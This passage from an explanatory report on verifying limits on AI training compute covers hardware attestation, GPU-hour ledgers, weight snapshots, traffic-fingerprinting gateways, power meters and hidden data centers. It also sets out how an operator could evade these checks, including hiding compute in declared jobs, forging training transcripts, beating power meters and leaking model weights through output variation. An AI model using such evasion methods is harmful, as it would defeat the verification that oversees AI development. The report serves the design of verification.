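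That position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because the provider's guards keep strangers away from the servers and the provider would lose business if customers learned that it had attacked them. When a compute limit applies to the operator, however, a verifier would worry most about the operator itself, which the vendors have excluded as an attacker. The operator employs the guards and can work on its own servers in private for months.

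A verifier could accept statements only from processors whose location and history it knows. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors as a defense. The Ritual employee's essay describes an Intel proposal, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would help a customer that trusts the operator, but not a verifier that suspects it. Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, instead sends people to confirm which provider has a given machine. Treaty inspectors could do the same and then seal the servers, though checking every processor at a large site would take a lot of work.

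### Apple's published server software

Apple already publishes the software of some of its own servers so that outsiders can check it. It introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and it promises that even its own staff cannot read the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how users' devices enforce part of that promise:

1. Apple records the measurements of all the servers' code in a public append-only log.
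2. It publishes the software within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first.
3. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's attested measurements against the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it.

If Apple installed unlisted software on a server, devices would not send it requests. A developer training its own model does not need requests from outsiders, so a verifier could not stop the training by rejecting its attestation. The GPUs themselves would have to block the work, or the verifier would need some other penalty.

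The delay before publication would also be too long for a compute limit, because a large training run can finish well within 90 days. A verifier would need to examine the scheduler's source code before the operator used it.

Apple takes physical attacks more seriously than Intel and AMD do. It photographs each server's components at high resolution, seals the server, and checks it again at the data center while an outside observer watches. Apple also prevents an attacker from steering a chosen user's requests to a compromised server, so a few compromised servers would expose only a small share of requests. Preventing this steering does not help enforce a compute limit, because every compromised server adds its full capacity to a forbidden training run.

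Apple still designs the servers, signs their code and controls the software on the devices that check them. Outside researchers can find flaws or broken promises in the published software, but they depend on Apple's hardware to report accurately what is running. Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, initially let outsiders verify less. Google had an external auditor review the design and planned to let outsiders verify more later.

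In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host servers so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* adds that, for components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A dishonest manufacturer could not forge the combined evidence alone. Two rival states could likewise each supply a security chip for every declared server and accept only statements signed by both chips.

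Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. A similar ledger of AI chips would prevent an operator from secretly removing a server from the record, but not from leaving one out in the first place.

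## Checking an operator's usage records from outside

A verifier who doesn't trust an operator's job history can treat it as a declaration, compare it with evidence from outside the operator's software, and work out how much computing the operator could still be hiding.

### Accounting for every GPU-hour

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe this approach as compute accounting, a term they credit to Baker and colleagues. In outline, it has four steps:

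1. Inspectors count the chips at a site, check their serial numbers and install cameras, so that nobody can add or remove chips unnoticed.
2. The operator assigns every GPU-hour to a declared use.
3. The verifier checks a sample of the entries.
4. The operator shows that the remaining hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and reports on 30 days, which gives 7.2 million GPU-hours. Its ledger might look like this:

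| Declared use | GPU-hours | Share | How the verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a permitted model | 3,600,000 | 50% | Re-run parts of the training |
| Running a chatbot | 2,520,000 | 35% | Re-run a sample of its answers |
| Idle or under repair | 720,000 | 10% | Measure power draw |
| Unexplained | 360,000 | 5% | No evidence |

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the unexplained hours allow about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below a limit of 10^24 but five times a limit of 10^23. A cautious verifier would assume that any hidden work ran at the H100's full 8-bit speed, and the same hours would then allow 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

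The largest gap a verifier can accept follows from the threshold:

allowed gap = threshold ÷ (number of chips × hours × FLOP per chip-hour)

| Threshold in FLOP | 30 days, 16-bit at 40% utilisation | 30 days, 8-bit at full speed | One year, 8-bit at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.016% |
| 10^24 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| 10^25 | 98% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 10^26 | Out of reach | Out of reach | 16% |

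The last column matters because a training run can continue from one month to the next. A gap of 5% every month adds up to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, even at 40% utilisation. The allowable percentage gap also shrinks as sites grow, so the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s would have to account for all but 0.16% of its hours to rule out a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP. Honest operators may find that hard, because crashes, restarts and repairs leave hours that are difficult to document.

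An operator can also hide compute inside a job that really ran. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may perform 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could claim to have repeated calculations when it had not, and use the time for something else. If the permitted training job in the ledger could have finished in a quarter fewer hours, the operator could have hidden 900,000 GPU-hours in it, two and a half times the unexplained amount. The verifier therefore has to estimate how long each job should have taken as well as confirm that it ran.

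Scher and Thiergart suggest one check that avoids this problem. Inspectors could divide some of the chips into groups of, say, 128, with very slow connections to the outside, much as a provider could split up a leased cluster. A group could still run a text chatbot but could not efficiently join a large training run, whatever jobs it ran. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. The limit would also block some permitted work, such as generating video, and it has the same weakness against training methods that exchange little data.

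Re-running a job is much more intrusive, because the verifier's equipment needs the operator's code, data and model. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. They propose using a data center trusted by both sides that would report only whether the job matched the declaration. Both sides would need to be confident that it leaked nothing else.

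### Weight snapshots and re-run training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of enforcing training limits by re-running parts of a job. Shavit adapted proof of learning, an earlier method for showing who had trained a model.

Each chip in a training run holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Shavit's scheme uses them as a fingerprint of the run:

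1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the weights to the operator's storage and records a hash of them.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of the training, with its data, settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The operator supplies a transcript for each hash. The verifier re-runs a few short segments, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking that the result is close to the next.

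The moments have to be random because the operator could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, the chance of catching it is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^s, with q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

Here s is the number of chips that inspectors check, C is the number at the site, T is the interval in days, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and H is the limit. The first part of q is the smallest share of the chips that could perform H FLOP within the interval. The second part is the chance that a given chip has saved at least one snapshot.

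Shavit assumes that each chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day and saves a snapshot every ten days on average. At the site with 10,000 H100s and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, at least 386 chips, or 3.9%, would have to work for the full 30 days to reach the limit, and 95% of them would have saved a snapshot. Each inspection therefore has a 3.7% chance of finding evidence, and 62 inspections have a 90% chance of finding it at least once.

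That result applies to runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped in time. To catch runs that only just reach 10^24, the verifier would set H at half that amount and inspect about 125 chips a month.

Shavit also estimated how many inspections would be needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

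The scheme's weak point is that the transcript could be forged. An operator could claim that the weights in a snapshot were a random starting point rather than the result of training. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting afresh. Shavit would prevent both by requiring operators to generate starting weights from a short number using a known formula, so that the verifier can repeat the calculation. But Shavit left open whether a well-funded operator could construct a more elaborate forgery. The scheme also needs secure firmware, which many chips already sold cannot support.

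Later researchers have worked on the re-running step. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that three types of GPU gave different results even with the same software, random seed and settings meant to prevent variation. Honest repetitions can therefore differ, which makes exact comparison impossible. The paper proposes a way to control these differences. *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines re-running with attestation and adds a check that the finished model belongs to the recorded run.

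*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of detecting fabricated training runs, using 2,700 runs of small models. Statistical tests could not tell a fabricated run from an honest one if the forger had copied genuine training statistics, but re-running randomly chosen segments did catch such forgeries. If a share x of the segments is fabricated, the chance that k random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − x)^k, so 29 checks have a 95% chance of exposing a run that is 10% fabricated. The forger must commit to the whole record before learning which segments the verifier will check.

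The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained its own reference model. That would be infeasible for a frontier model. Re-running the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the largest model had only about 500,000 parameters, so the study provides little evidence about errors on thousands of GPUs. The procedure also checks only whether a declared run is genuine. An operator could submit a perfect record of one run and leave out another, so the verifier still needs the ledger.

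### Fingerprinting a site's outside traffic

A verifier could also watch what leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would record all traffic between a data center and the outside world. They have not built it. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It uses random numbers to which both sides contribute, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
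2. It computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to produce the original data in a secure facility and re-run the computation behind it.

Optical splitters copy the signals inside the gateway so that each side can check the other's equipment without having to trust a processor the other supplied. The operator can confirm, for instance, that the verifier receives only hashes.

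The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes of its own traffic for a year, and that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

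The gateway reveals little to the verifier as long as each hash covers enough text. If a hash covered fewer than about seven tokens, a verifier with one specialised chip could guess the text in under a month. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per hash. Re-running the sampled computations still exposes models and user data to the secure facility.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden training out of the site, though it cannot stop the training itself. Whether it can keep the results in is uncertain, because small differences between GPUs make a model's answers slightly unpredictable. The verifier has to tolerate some variation, and an operator could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. At a site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte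 model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues expect methods that make a model's answers exactly repeatable to prevent most of this leakage.

Someone could also carry the model out on a disk or send it through a hidden radio, so the site would need physical monitoring. An operator might not need to move the model if it could use the model inside the data center and send out only short results.

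### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could look for hidden work with its own meter on the power cable. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work a dishonest operator could still hide.

They assumed a perfect meter and a declared job that really ran. The total energy is then the sum of three parts:

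energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The meter shows only total electricity use. In measurements on NVIDIA A100s, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers in the calculation. Multiplying zeros used the least. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. The overhead varied by about 41 watts.

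An operator can therefore run its declared job on numbers that need little energy and spend the savings on hidden work. The total still looks like an honest job with more demanding numbers. If the declared job uses a share h of the GPU's 16-bit capacity, the most the meter could miss, as a multiple of that capacity, is the smaller of two amounts:

- (1.09 × h + 0.13) ÷ 0.51, the hidden work that the spare energy could pay for
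- 2 × (1 − h), the hidden 8-bit work that would fit in the remaining time.

The two are equal at h = 0.42, where the hidden work is 1.16 times the GPU's full 16-bit capacity. This is a worst case that real hardware may not reach. But Kimpson and colleagues carried out an attack in which a dishonest run used the same total energy as an honest one while performing hidden work equal to 41% of capacity.

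The limit is much tighter if the verifier has other information. The last column of the table applies the results from single A100s to the site with 10,000 H100s, on the untested assumption that they carry over.

| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work, as a multiple of 16-bit capacity | Hidden operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and the declared job's number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
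| Also the energy the declared job needs, from re-running it | 0.34 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles one of two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Also that the GPU was in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

Even in the last row, the site could hide more than 10^24 operations. The second row also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which changes the energy per operation. A power meter cannot measure clock speed, and no verifier can yet observe it reliably. Without knowing the clock speed, re-running the job leaves the limit at about 1. The third row depends on an assumption about what the operator wants to hide, which no measurement can confirm.

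The researchers read the energy from a counter on the GPU, so an external meter would add further errors. They also used only the total energy, though the pattern of power draw over time may help show what kind of work is running, as it did for the classifiers that read the GPU's own sensors. A power meter reveals less of the operator's confidential information than the other methods because it requires no code or data. But the two easiest ways to tighten the limit, knowing the number format and re-running the job, do require code or data.

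### Facilities that nobody declared

An operator could pass every one of these checks at one site and train a forbidden model at another. The ledger covers only listed chips, inspectors sample only chips they know about, and gateways and meters monitor only the sites where they are installed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds fall.

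The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have identifiable owners too. Using these data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

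Satellites can find many large data centers by their cooling equipment. This works down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if the owner has not tried to hide the site. In one test, a classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier could rule out an actively hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

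Some researchers have suggested that a state might hide a data center under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether such a site could host a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and engineers often have to fix such faults by hand. Heat from an underwater site would be hard to detect, but construction would be easier to notice because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

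Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because few factories make advanced chips and many small sites can train one model together. Shavit proposed a directory that records each chip's owner from the factory onwards, which inspectors would test by asking to see randomly chosen chips. This could work well for new chips. But someone would first have to find the millions already sold or persuade their owners to declare them, and a state planning to cheat could leave some of its chips out of the directory from the start.
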